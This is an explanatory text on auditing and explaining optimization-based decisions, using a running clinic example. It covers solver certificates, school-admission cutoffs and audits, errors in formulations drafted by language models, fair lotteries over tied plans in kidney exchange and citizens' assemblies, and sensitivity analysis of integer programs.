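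The solver SCIP can write VIPR certificates. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that logging and checking add no more time than the solving itself takes. For this, SCIP calculates in exact fractions, whereas solvers normally round their numbers and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints. VIPR also has a checker with a machine-checked correctness proof. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents another checker, which translates the certificate into a logical formula for a different type of solver.

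VIPR cannot yet certify presolving, the step in which SCIP simplifies the problem before it starts searching, so the certificate covers only the simplified problem. If a bug in presolving dropped the clinic's set-up hour, the checker would accept the result.

### Checks by the people affected

All these checks need the complete data, and a school district can't publish every family's list of schools. It can instead publish each school's cutoff, which is the lowest priority score among the pupils admitted there. A pupil can then go down her own list to the first school whose cutoff she meets. Under deferred acceptance, that should be the school she was assigned.

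Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish a pupil's doubt about whether the district computed her match correctly from her doubt about whether it used the promised procedure at all. They prove that cutoffs can resolve the first doubt. To resolve the second, the district must also ask pupils for one school at a time and give them feedback during the procedure, instead of collecting complete lists at the start. In a laboratory experiment, they compared different ways of running deferred acceptance by how well participants could use the feedback to verify their own matches. The results strongly supported both solutions.

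Reserved seats make cutoffs harder for students to use. Hu and Zhang, in *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions*, ask when a student can check both her school and her type of seat using only her own score and the published cutoffs. They describe a confusing case in which two students from the same middle school get reserved seats while a classmate who ranks between them gets an open one. They show that, among procedures where students never lose by ranking schools honestly and nobody is assigned an unacceptable school, only deferred acceptance with one of two specific rules for filling the seats allows this check.

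Cutoffs alone can't settle the second doubt. Suppose that Cleo, in the three-pupil example, had put East first. Deferred acceptance would then give Ana her first choice, South, and Ben his, North. An official sends Ana to North and Ben to South instead. Ana sees that South went to Ben, who has priority there, as she would expect if he had applied to it. Ben can explain losing North in the same way. Even if the two compare lists, they can't rule out that Cleo applied to North and set off the original chain of rejections. All three pupils have to pool what they know to detect the error.

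Grigoryan and Möller (2023) define an auditability index in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*. The index is the smallest number k such that, for every departure from the announced procedure, some group of at most k participants can detect it by pooling their own applications, priorities and results. In the worst case, the index of deferred acceptance equals the total number of applicants.

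Immediate acceptance, an older procedure in which each school's offers are final in each round, has an index of only 2. A school's seats go first to the pupils who ranked it first, so after any wrong assignment some pair of pupils can show that one of them holds a seat the other should have. But families have to guess where they stand a chance before deciding which school to put first. Boston and several other districts switched to deferred acceptance, which is harder to audit but in theory removes the need to guess. Seattle and Miami-Dade were among the districts still using immediate acceptance when the paper was revised in 2024.

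Applicants' own information limits the harm a hidden departure from the rule can do. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, proves that a departure from deferred acceptance can go unnoticed by every individual participant only if it always produces a stable matching. This holds even when pupils know only their own scores, their own assignment and the schools' capacities and cutoffs. A district could therefore hide the switch that cost Ana and Ben their first choices, but if it gave away a seat to which a disappointed applicant had a stronger claim, that applicant could notice.

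These guarantees assume correct scores and an admissions process that goes through the matching program. Real failures often break one of these assumptions, and a proof log from the matching software would not have caught any of the following cases. In 2020, Boston wrongly rejected dozens of applicants to its exam schools. A student's tutor noticed that the official admissions score did not fit the student's grades. A similar error followed in 2023, despite an external audit. In Chicago, the school board's inspector general examined more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed the audit, though some of these may have been only documentation errors. Grigoryan and Möller recount that some principals had turned away applicants over attendance concerns, and that many did not know all the rules.

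### The parents' audit in New York City

About 150,000 pupils a year go through New York City's middle- and high-school match, which uses deferred acceptance and breaks ties with one lottery number per pupil. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (Marian, 2023) describes how parents audited the match from outside. The education department at first refused to release the lottery numbers, arguing that families could not understand such long strings of digits and letters. It released them after parents filed freedom-of-information requests. Marian, a computer scientist, then worked out from families' survey answers that the department sorts the strings from left to right, so the first two characters show roughly where a pupil stands in the lottery order.

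For each school, she took the worst lottery number that had received an offer and the best that had not, since the cutoff lies between them. Surprisingly, applicants to Manhattan/Hunter Science High School still needed a good lottery number to get in even though the school asked for an essay, because it gave everyone who submitted one the top score.

The parents also found a clear breach of a stated rule. The department had told families that each applicant would get a new random number for every waitlist. Parents compared their waitlist positions and suspected that the numbers were being reused. In July 2022 the department confirmed that it had not redrawn them for some schools, so pupils with a bad number in the main round kept it on those schools' waitlists.

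The survey was small and unrepresentative. For high schools it drew 253 responses in 2022 and 647 by May 2023, compared with 70,000 to 75,000 applicants a year, and covered about a quarter of the schools. Between 7% and 9% of respondents had low incomes, compared with roughly 72% of applicants. As Marian notes, the skew leaves many cutoffs unknown but does not invalidate the ones she found. A sample like this can catch an error that affects many families in the same way, such as the one in the waitlist numbers, but is unlikely to catch a single admission that broke the rules.

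An auditor with the department's files could search for every blocking pair. High-school applicants list at most 12 schools, so the search would take no more than 900,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do quickly. But when parents requested the cutoffs, the department replied that it had no compilation of them and that producing one would take extensive programming. Marian found this worrying, because any serious check of the match should produce the cutoffs as a by-product.

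Since then, the department has published a web page about high-school "offer chances", which *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026) cites. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) still describes the lottery process as undisclosed, and says that officials justify this by citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. The fear of gaming is a weak reason when it concerns how parents order their lists, since ranking schools honestly is always best. It is a stronger reason when it concerns which 12 schools they include. But Marian argues that families should have this information, because without it they waste places on their lists on schools they cannot get into and may end up with no match.

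### A valid proof about the wrong problem

A certificate shows that the program followed the rule in the file. *A Safe Computational Framework* notes that VIPR verifies a result only against the integer program written in the certificate.

Suppose an analyst forgets the clinic's set-up hour and writes the limit as n + 2h ≤ 8. At w = 1.5, the solver would treat all three hard-to-treat patients and two ordinary ones, for a score of 9.5. It could correctly prove that this is the best possible score under that formula, but the plan would take nine hours once the set-up hour is included. A formula can also defeat the policy even when it is written as intended, as when Boston's processing order largely cancelled its reserve for children living near a school.

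Mistakes in writing the formula matter more now that language models can draft optimization models from plain-language descriptions. Programs that fail to run are the lesser problem, because someone will notice. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that only 21% to 31% of failures are pure coding errors, which a solver's error messages can help to fix. The other programs run without errors but solve the wrong problem. Accuracy is close to the maximum on simple benchmarks. On tasks that combine several requirements, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a model that a solver could solve in 91.1% of cases, but the formulation was correct in only 0.5% of cases.

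Other studies find the same pattern. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), the share of generated models that reached the right objective value was consistently lower than the share that compiled. *SemOPT* (2026) presents a method for repairing such errors and classifies the 40 that remained. Nine were in the general approach, 28 in the mathematical model and only three in the code. Within the mathematical model, constraints were the largest source of error, probably because descriptions often leave them implicit, just as a clinic's staff might not think to mention the set-up hour.

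Incorrect formulations also tend to look right. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) examined 100 incorrect formulations by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that on average only about a third of the components were wrong. Stronger models make fewer mistakes. In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025), GPT-5 consistently beat the two older models tested, and newer systems have since overtaken it. The best current systems therefore probably have lower error rates than those above, but errors in a formulation that runs and is mostly right are still hard to catch, however rare they are.

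Certificates can help with part of this. *RPX* (2026) certifies how a model rewritten by an AI agent relates to the original, so an organization can let an agent reformulate a problem to make it faster to solve. The organization still needs to check separately whether the original model matches the plain-language description.

One such check is ReLoop, a method described in the survey. It changes a number in the problem and tests whether the best score changes too. If the clinic's set-up took two hours instead of one, the best score at w = 1.5 should fall from 8.5 to 8. In the analyst's faulty model it would stay at 9.5, which shows that the model omits the set-up. This check raised the share of correct formulations by Claude Opus from 22.6% to 31.1%.

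The test can also raise false alarms. At w = 1 the best plan includes no hard-to-treat patients, so the score stays at 8 however long the set-up takes, even in a correct model. The test also works only for requirements that somebody has thought to vary. A nurse who knows the clinic could catch the analyst's mistake by reading the proposed schedule and adding up the hours.

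## Ties and near-ties among the best solutions

A certificate can prove that no plan scores higher than the solver's, but other plans may score just as high. At w = 1, the clinic has 45 tied plans, each leaving out a different pair of ordinary patients, and the clinic's rule does not favour any pair over another.

Organizations often let a solver stop once the optimality gap is small enough, so near-ties also become possible results. If the clinic accepts a gap of 12.5% of the best score, which is one point out of 8, the solver may stop at (6,1), (5,2) or (4,3), which all score 7. Of the 3,466 selections that fit into the day, 1,291 score at least 7. The clinic might treat all three hard-to-treat patients or none of them, depending on where the search stops.

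The solver's pick among tied plans is not random either. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three places left and five applicants, including twins who will only come together. The school can admit the three other pupils, or the twins and any one of the others, so four plans tie. On their default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always chose the three other pupils, whatever order the researchers entered the data in, so the twins would never get in, although nobody had decided to exclude them.

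### Payments in electricity markets

In many wholesale electricity markets, a grid operator decides each day which generators will run in each hour of the next day, aiming for the lowest total cost. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, showed in a case with 17 generators that schedules with almost the same total cost could pay individual generators very differently. These differences matter when the plants have competing owners, because one plant's gain offsets another's loss only if the same company owns both.

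Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the test with 276 generators and real offers from New England. They first used an older approximate method to produce 11 schedules that cost 0.53% to 1.82% more than the cheapest schedule. In each, 109 to 141 generators earned a different surplus than they would have under the cheapest schedule.

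Branch and bound came much closer to the optimum but did not remove the problem. The first schedule it found cost about $400 more than the optimum of $8.07 million, a gap of 0.005%, yet it nearly doubled the price of electricity in one hour, from $59.72 to $114.95 per megawatt-hour. Two generators had submitted identical costs and operating limits, but all five near-optimal schedules the solver found on the way to the cheapest one treated them differently. Only the cheapest schedule treated them identically.

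Solvers are much faster now and would probably get closer to the optimum in the same time. But getting closer did not reliably make the differences in pay smaller. In a more detailed model of the same market, one near-optimal schedule changed generators' surpluses by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour. The next four schedules were all closer to the optimum but changed surpluses by 17 to 20 cents.

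Many operators make up the shortfall when a generator's revenue does not cover the costs stated in its offer. These payments removed almost all the differences between the branch-and-bound schedules and the optimum in the simpler model, but some differences remained in the detailed model. An operator can at least compensate generators for part of the harm, whereas a kidney exchange cannot do this with money for a patient it leaves out.

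### Who is in the best kidney exchange

Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two or three such pairs can swap donors, and a donor with no specific patient in mind can start a longer chain. Programmes usually aim to arrange as many transplants as possible. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, point out that many plans often reach the maximum, and that which one a programme carries out depends heavily on the order of the input data and how programmers implemented the optimization.

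In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) compared a solver's usual choices with a lottery designed to raise the lowest chances of being matched. They used 25 pools drawn from the records of an American exchange programme, each with 200 patient-donor pairs and ten donors without a patient. The lottery arranged just as many transplants as the solver and gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the solver almost always left out.

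A programme can find out whom the ties affect without listing every optimal plan. Demeulemeester and colleagues solve the problem once, then again for each person, with that person's result reversed. If the best score stays the same, the person is in some optimal plans but not in others. If it falls, every optimal plan gives that person the same result. In simulated pools of 70 pairs, an average of about 30 pairs were in some optimal plans but not all, and classifying every pair in a pool took about a second.

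For the clinic at w = 1, this takes at most 14 solves. Each of the ten ordinary patients is in some of the best plans, while Rosa and the other two hard-to-treat patients are in none. If an ordinary patient who missed out complains, she can fairly ask how the clinic broke the tie she lost. Rosa lost because of w, so no way of breaking ties would have helped her.

### Adding a second objective

The simplest remedy is to specify how to choose between plans with equal scores. The optimizer first finds the best score on the main objective. It then adds a constraint that holds this score fixed and picks the remaining plan that does best on a second objective, such as total waiting time. Some kidney exchange programmes rank several criteria this way, and researchers have also proposed breaking ties using moral preferences gathered from surveys.

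A second objective may still leave many ties. Three-way swaps are harder to organize than two-way swaps. When Chang and colleagues also required the optimizer to use as few three-way swaps as possible, people's chances under the team's lottery hardly changed.

Loosening the constraint on the main score is also risky. If the clinic accepted any plan within one point of the best and then, as a tie-break, treated as many hard-to-treat patients as it could, it would choose (4,3) over (8,0) and treat half as many people.

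### Lotteries over the best plans

An organization with no further reason to prefer one plan can draw lots. Giving every tied plan the same chance doesn't give every person the same chance. The twins are in three of the school's four plans, so they would have a 75% chance of getting in, while each of the other pupils would have a 50% chance. If the school instead chooses the plan with the three single pupils with a probability of 40% and each of the other three plans with a probability of 20%, all five pupils have a 60% chance.

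| How the school chooses | Chance for each twin | Chance for each other pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's default | 0% | 100% |
| Every plan equally likely | 75% | 50% |
| Random order of pupils | 70% | 53% |
| Lowest chance as high as possible | 60% | 60% |

Equal chances are not always possible. Suppose one plan treats only patient A, a second treats B and C, and a third treats B and D. To give A, C and D equal chances, each plan must have a probability of one third, which gives B a chance of two thirds. In such cases, the leximin rule makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next-lowest, and so on.

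To compute the first step, let p(s) be the probability of plan s, and let a(i,s) be 1 if plan s includes person i and 0 otherwise. The problem is:

maximize γ

subject to Σ p(s) × a(i,s) ≥ γ for every person i, where the sum runs over all the best plans, the probabilities add up to 1 and none is negative.

This is a linear program, but a real problem can have far too many tied plans to list. Demeulemeester and colleagues therefore add plans only as the lottery needs them. For the clinic's ten ordinary patients, the method could run like this:

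1. Start with two of the best plans, one without patients 1 and 2 and one without patients 3 and 4.
2. Solve the linear program for these plans. Each gets a probability of 50%, so patients 1 to 4 have a 50% chance and the others are certain of a place.
3. Take each person's shadow price from the linear program. It is above zero only for people whose low chances are holding γ down.
4. Ask the optimizer for a plan that still scores 8 and includes people with the largest possible total of shadow prices. It might find one without patients 5 and 6.
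5. Add this plan and solve again. The lowest chance rises to two thirds, and with two more plans to 80%.

A lottery among five plans, each leaving out a different pair of patients, thus gives all ten patients an 80% chance of a place. No lottery can give the worst-off patient a better chance, because with eight places for ten patients the average chance is 80%. In larger problems, the method then holds constant the chances it cannot raise further and repeats the steps for everyone else. The final lottery needs at most one more plan than there are people.

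Drawing a random order of people is quicker. Each person in turn narrows the best plans to those that include them, if any do. If all scores are whole numbers, the optimizer can do this in a single run by adding a bonus of 1/2 for including the first person, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Each bonus is worth more than all the later ones together, so people earlier in the order take priority. All the bonuses add up to less than 1, so they can't make a worse plan win. Even if Rosa came first in the draw, a plan that included her would score less than 8. In the kidney-exchange tests by Demeulemeester and colleagues, the lowest chance under a random order was always at least 40% of the highest achievable.

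Shuffling the data before each run is easier still, but the evidence on it conflicts. Chang and colleagues found that shuffling the variables and constraints came close to their leximin lottery. In a simulation of 25 monthly rounds with two- and three-way swaps, both methods cut the average wait of matched pairs from 2.94 to 2.80 months, with almost exactly the same number of matches. Demeulemeester and colleagues found that in almost all pools of 70 pairs, shuffling the order of the people left someone with less than 5% of the chance that everyone could have been guaranteed.

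The two studies used different data and formulations and measured different things. Chang and colleagues mostly measured the spread of chances across the whole pool, which can look good even if one person has almost no chance. Shuffling takes almost no extra work, but it does not guarantee anyone a chance, as the twins' case shows.

A lottery can be fair only if the formula still permits all the best plans. Modellers often speed up a solver by adding constraints that remove interchangeable plans. For example, if the clinic required the solver to take ordinary patients in file order, the best score would still be 8, but the last two patients in the file would have no chance in any lottery over the remaining plans.

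### A draw the public can watch

When a lottery runs inside a computer, people have to trust that the draw was honest. Organizers of citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who discuss a policy question, have found a way to avoid relying on that trust. They invite people at random, and those who agree to take part form a pool. Some groups agree far more often than others, so a simple draw from the pool would produce an unrepresentative panel, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains. The organizers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age and gender.

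Quotas make some volunteers' chances of selection unequal. If women make up a quarter of the pool but must fill half of the panel, each woman needs on average three times the chance of each man. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced algorithms that make the chances as equal as the quotas allow, but onlookers can't see whether a given volunteer had any chance.

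Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) make this hidden lottery visible in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*. The organizers compute the fairest probabilities and build a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, that matches them as closely as possible. A panel can appear more than once. The organizers publish the list without names and draw three numbered balls to pick the panel. A volunteer who is on 237 of the panels has a 23.7% chance of being chosen, which anyone can check by counting. Organizers in Michigan used this kind of draw in 2020.

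Rounding the probabilities to fit a list makes selection slightly less fair. In 11 real cases, the best method for building the list reduced the lowest chance of selection by at most 0.21 percentage points. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia also prove that a list of m panels with k members each can always keep everyone's chance within k/m of its original value. For panels of 30 people and a list of 1,000, that limit is 3 percentage points. Adding a fourth ball allows 10,000 panels and lowers the limit to 0.3 points.

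Organizers who fill the list with randomly drawn panels need a longer list. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calculates that for a pool of 1,000 people, 10,000 random panels are at least 99% likely to keep each person's chance of selection within 2.5% of the intended chance.

Watching the draw does not show that the list was fair. Someone who is on nearly every panel may belong to a group that few volunteers came from, or the organizers may have favoured them. The published chances look the same in both cases. A certificate could help, because a solver can in principle prove that a lottery is optimal, meaning that no other lottery would give the worst-off volunteer a better chance.

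### What a lottery ignores

Critics can object that a lottery ignores differences that matter. One of the clinic's ordinary patients may have waited for months and another for two days, but drawing lots gives them the same chance.

Demeulemeester and colleagues restrict the lottery to plans that the decision-maker already considers equally desirable. If waiting time matters, the clinic should include it in the objective or make it a second objective, and draw lots only if a tie remains. Like a lottery, a solver's default choice ignores how long people have waited, but it may also leave out the same people every time. Restricting the lottery works only if the clinic has recorded what matters. A doctor who knows that a patient's condition is getting worse needs to report it before the draw, because an official who can order a second draw can keep drawing until a favoured patient wins.

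This defence does not apply to lotteries over near-ties. The clinic does not regard (8,0) and (4,3) as equally good at w = 1, so if it drew lots between them, it would sometimes treat four people when the rule requires eight.

An organization may want to accept a slightly lower score, because a lottery over the best plans gives nothing to people who are in none of them. *Fairness Without Discrimination* notes that kidney exchange plans more often exclude people with fewer compatible donors. Chang and colleagues prove that when only two- and three-way swaps are allowed, including any one pair that could take part in a swap lowers the total by at most three transplants. In the worst case, the new three-way swap breaks up two others, so three patients get a kidney instead of six. In about half of their pools, accepting plans with at most one transplant fewer than the maximum gave every such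 pair some chance of being included.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022) go further and consider lotteries over all feasible exchange plans, balancing the expected number of transplants against a fairness score. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that this balance can give very poor plans a chance of being selected, and would instead admit only plans within a stated percentage of the best score. Someone must still choose that percentage, which is a value judgement, just as choosing w is.

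### Alternatives for people to compare

People can judge more easily whether a near-tie is acceptable if they see what the other plans would do. To get a second plan, the analyst can add a constraint, called a no-good cut, that requires at least one decision to differ from the first plan, and then run the solver again. Repeating this eventually lists every plan that is good enough. But the second plan may differ from the first by only one patient, and an official would learn little from seeing 45 versions of (8,0).

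Farnadi and colleagues describe a way to get a shorter list by requiring each new plan to include someone whom all the earlier plans left out. The list shows everyone who could get a place, but it can make a person's place look certain when it isn't. If three people compete for two places, two plans are enough to include everybody, and one person will be in both, even though a third plan would do just as well without them.

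An analyst can also ask for the plan that changes the most people's results while staying within a set distance of the best score. Suppose the clinic's first plan treats ordinary patients 1 to 8, and the analyst allows a loss of one point. The most different plan within that limit treats all three hard-to-treat patients and patient 9. Twelve of the thirteen patients get a different result, and both plans turn away patient 10.

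Officials should compare such plans without seeing names, because otherwise they could easily do someone a favour when choosing by hand among near-ties. If they prefer the second plan because it treats Rosa's group, that is again a reason to raise w.

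## Sensitivity analysis: how far the answer depends on weights and limits

Sensitivity analysis works out how the best plan and its score change when a number in the problem changes. An official who wants the clinic to treat more hard-to-treat patients can use it to find how far the weight w must rise before the plan changes, and a manager who could pay for another hour can use it to find how much that hour would add to the score. It is easiest for linear programs, whose solutions can include fractions.

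### Shadow prices and ranges

Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, uses the example of a factory that makes c chairs and t tables. Each chair earns 40 and each table 30:

maximize 40c + 30t

subject to 2c + t ≤ 100 (labour) and c + 2t ≤ 80 (material).

The best plan makes 40 chairs and 20 tables, earns 2,200 and uses up both resources.

A shadow price is the change in the best score for each unit by which a limit is relaxed. The factory's shadow prices are the prices of labour (p) and material (q) at which the resources in each product cost exactly what the product earns. Solving 2p + q = 40 and p + 2q = 30 gives p = 16.67 and q = 6.67. At these prices the factory's resources are worth 2,200 in total, which also proves that no plan can earn more.

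In general, for the problem of maximizing c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the shadow prices y solve a second linear program, called the dual:

minimize b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0.

The primal and dual programs have the same best score. If the limits change by a small amount Δ, the best score changes by y·Δ, where y is the vector of shadow prices. A limit that the plan does not use up has a shadow price of zero.

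The manager should buy extra labour if it costs less than 16.67 a unit. In a public system, the value of an extra unit is usually measured in points, so it depends on the weights that define a point.

Ranging shows how far one number can move, with the others held fixed, before the answer goes out of date:

| Number | Present value | Range | What stays the same within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
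| Labour | 100 | 40 to 160 | Shadow prices |
| Material | 80 | 50 to 200 | Shadow prices |
| Profit per chair | 40 | 15 to 60 | Numbers of chairs and tables |
| Profit per table | 30 | 20 to 80 | Numbers of chairs and tables |

If the factory loses 20 units of material, it makes a different mix of products, but its profit falls by exactly 20 × 6.67. If the profit on a chair rises to 55, the factory earns 2,800 from the same 40 chairs and 20 tables. Two managers who disagree about whether a chair earns 30 or 50 can see from the last two rows that they don't have to resolve the question, because the best plan is the same either way.

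Parametric analysis moves a number across its whole range and records every point at which the shadow prices or the plan change. Between these points, the best score follows a straight line. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to the decisions. In a linear program, moving a limit can shift the decisions gradually while the shadow prices jump, whereas moving a weight can shift the prices gradually while the decisions jump. An official who watches only the score could miss a jump in the decisions, which people have to live with.

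### What breaks with whole numbers

The clinic can't treat half a patient, so its hours have no single price. If it keeps w at 1 and lengthens the day, the best score changes as follows:

| Hours in the day | Best score | Added by the last hour | Added according to the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 6/7 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 6/7 |
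| 13 | 12 | 1 | 6/7 |

The ninth and tenth hours go to the last two ordinary patients. An eleventh hour adds nothing, because the first hard-to-treat patient takes three hours, including set-up. With twelve hours the clinic can treat nine ordinary patients and one hard-to-treat patient, and with thirteen it can treat all ten ordinary patients and one hard-to-treat patient.

The linear approximation allows the clinic to give each hard-to-treat patient a seventh of the treatment, with only a seventh of the set-up. Treating all three patients takes seven hours and adds 6 points, so the approximation values each hour from the eleventh to the seventeenth at 6/7 of a point. These values add up to the correct total, but each one is wrong for its own hour.

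Two rules that hold for linear programs also fail here. First, a limit with room to spare can still matter. With eleven hours, the clinic can treat its ten ordinary patients and leave an hour unused, yet a twelfth hour would add a point. Fellahi gives a clearer case, in which a factory assigns five tasks to three production lines. The cheapest assignment costs 43 and leaves half of line A's capacity idle, but one more unit of capacity on line A would cut the cost to 41 because two tasks would then fit there. Second, the linear approximation can understate the value of extra capacity. In the linear approximation, that unit is worth 0.5, a quarter of what it saves.

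An extra hour can also matter to a patient when its value is zero. With eleven hours, treating four ordinary patients and all three hard-to-treat patients scores 10, the same as treating the ten ordinary patients. The extra hour adds nothing to the score, but Rosa, who was certain to be rejected without it, now depends on how the tie is broken.

Software can hide these problems. When Fellahi requested shadow prices for an integer program, the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP raised an error, but HiGHS returned 0.0, which a reader could take for a real price. Shadow prices can mislead even in linear programs, because some programs have several valid sets of them. On a standard test problem, three solvers found the same best score but reported different shadow prices. The clinic's approximation has this ambiguity at ten hours, where losing an hour lowers the score by 1 point and gaining one raises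 it by 6/7 of a point.

Fellahi's library, pyoptexplain, works with models written in five common modelling languages and reports results using the constraint names from the model. It leaves out any number that the model and solver cannot support. It reports no shadow prices for an integer program, but the user can ask for those of the linear approximation, or have the library change or remove a limit and solve again.

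### Regions of weights

The range of possible weights splits into regions that each have one best plan. With an eight-hour day, the clinic has two regions, and the best plan changes from (8,0) to (4,3) at w = 4/3. The score is close to 8 on either side of that weight, but ten of the thirteen patients get a different result.

Suppose y lists a plan's totals on the various aims and λ lists the weights on those aims. The plan's region is the set of all λ for which λ·y ≥ λ·y′ for every other plan y′, which means the weights that make the plan best. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) collects proofs of several facts about these regions, which also hold when decisions must be whole numbers. Each region is convex, so if two sets of weights make the same plan best, any average of them does too. Two groups of officials who favour different weights in the same region therefore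 don't need to negotiate, since every compromise leads to the same plan.

Where two regions meet, their plans score equally. At w = 4/3, the clinic's two plans tie, and whether Rosa is treated depends on the tie-break. The plans (6,1) and (5,2) have no region because they are not best at any w, so a clinic that wants to treat exactly one or two hard-to-treat patients can't do so by adjusting the weight.

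With two aims, an analyst can find all the regions as follows:

1. Solve the problem with a very low weight and a very high one. For the clinic, w = 0 gives (8,0) and w = 10 gives (4,3).
2. Calculate the weight at which these two plans tie. Here 8 = 4 + 3w, so w = 4/3.
3. Solve the problem at that weight. If a new plan scores higher than the tied pair, it has a region between them, and the analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new plan and each of the other two.
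4. If no plan scores higher, the jump is at that weight.

The clinic needs only three solves. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) states the theorem behind step 2, that the weight at which two plans tie always lies between the two weights that produced them. With more aims, the regions share many borders, which take longer to compute. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) describes a method that avoids analysing those borders one pair of regions at a time.

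Analysts often try a grid of weights instead. A grid of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would show that the clinic's plan changes somewhere between 1 and 2. But if some plan were best only between 1.4 and 1.6, the grid would miss it. Istace and colleagues warn that sampling can skip or smooth over sudden changes like this.

An overseer should check how far the chosen weight is from the nearest value at which the plan changes. At w = 1, the clinic would have to raise the weight by a third to reach that value, but at w = 1.3 a rise of less than 3% would be enough. If the clinic had taken 1.3 from a survey with a 10% margin of error, the survey would not settle whether to treat Rosa, and someone would have to make that decision openly.

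Jumps are also hard to locate with a solver that stops early. At w = 1.3, (4,3) scores only 1.25% less than (8,0), so a solver that accepts any plan within 2% of the best could return different plans in two runs with the same weight.

### Larger problems and several changes at once

For most integer programs, the simplest reliable method is to change a number and solve again. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026) notes that Microsoft's cloud supply chain uses a system that does this for each planner's what-if question. Harder problems take longer to re-solve. Pyoptexplain saves time on linear programs by preparing the model once for many scenarios, but with HiGHS and SCIP this saved almost nothing on small integer programs, because solving took nearly all the time. A district whose problem takes an hour to solve could test about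 24 changes a day on one machine.

Deza and colleagues reuse the proof from the first solve instead of solving again, extending a method that Schrage and Wolsey published in 1985. The clinic's proof at w = 1.5 had two cases, one without hard-to-treat patients and one with at least one. These cases still cover every plan if the day grows to nine hours, but the limit on the score rises from 8 to 9 in the first case and from 8.5 to 9.5 in the second. So no plan can score above 9.5, though finding a plan that reaches 9.5 is a separate task.

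On four types of problem, this method took less than a millisecond per change on a graphics processor. Gurobi took 2,000 to 240,000 times as long to prove an equally good limit on the best possible score. When a single cost or price changed, the limits were on average within 0.35% of the true value. They were looser for changes in electricity demand, where some were more than 10% off.

The method can also prove that particular decisions stay the same in every best plan after a change, so an official would know whose results are secure. Its basic version did this for 10% to 74% of the yes-or-no decisions, depending on the type of problem and change. But the researchers gave it the best possible score for the changed problem, which an analyst would not normally know in advance.

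The main obstacle is that the first solve has to use plain branch and bound, without the simplifications that make commercial solvers fast. Within a 12-hour limit, this method finished only 68 of 250 electricity-scheduling problems. Gurobi solved changed versions of the selected problems in well under a second each, so an operator may as well solve these again.

Changes to the numbers inside a constraint, such as the length of an appointment, are harder to analyse than changes to a limit. If each hard-to-treat patient took 80 minutes instead of two hours, the clinic at w = 1 would treat all three and three ordinary patients, for a score of 9. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (Derval, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) describes this type of question as largely unresolved and offers ways to calculate guaranteed bounds on the best score across a range of values, including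 for problems with whole-number decisions.

Testing one number at a time can also miss combined effects. At w = 1.2 and eight hours, the clinic treats no hard-to-treat patients, and at w = 1 and eleven hours, Rosa's treatment depends on a tie-break. But at w = 1.2 and eleven hours, the best plan treats all three hard-to-treat patients.

One way to look for such effects is to change many numbers at random. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) presents CLEMO, a method that generates many problems close to the real one, solves each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the score and the decisions from the data. It also works with programs that find good solutions without proving them optimal. The fitting process penalizes predictions that contradict one another or break the constraints. In a two-variable example, formulas fitted separately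 to each decision predicted a plan that exceeded its limit by 17%.

CLEMO's formulas are approximations, and they are least reliable where the outcome jumps. A smooth curve fitted to samples of w between 1 and 2 would show Rosa's prospects improving gradually, when they actually change all at once at w = 4/3.

Pyoptexplain can run a robustness check, which shifts a whole group of numbers, such as all the limits, by 1% or 5% and reports whether the decisions and the score change. This shows whether small errors in the data matter, but a plan that stays the same at 5% may still change at 6%.

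### Whether it explains anything to a non-expert

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, argue that linear programs and the methods that solve them are too difficult to explain to non-experts. They class sensitivity analysis as "factual explanation", which starts from a change in the data and works out its effect. The people affected usually want the reverse, the smallest change that would give them the result they wanted, which counterfactual explanations aim to provide. They still see some use for what-if analysis. For example, a planner could force the model to open a health centre in a district that was refused one, then tell the district how much worse overall access would become.

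Goerigk and Hartisch make a similar argument in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022). They accept that sensitivity analysis can help people understand a solution, but say that knowing why a system recommends a solution is more important for non-experts than knowing how the system reached it.

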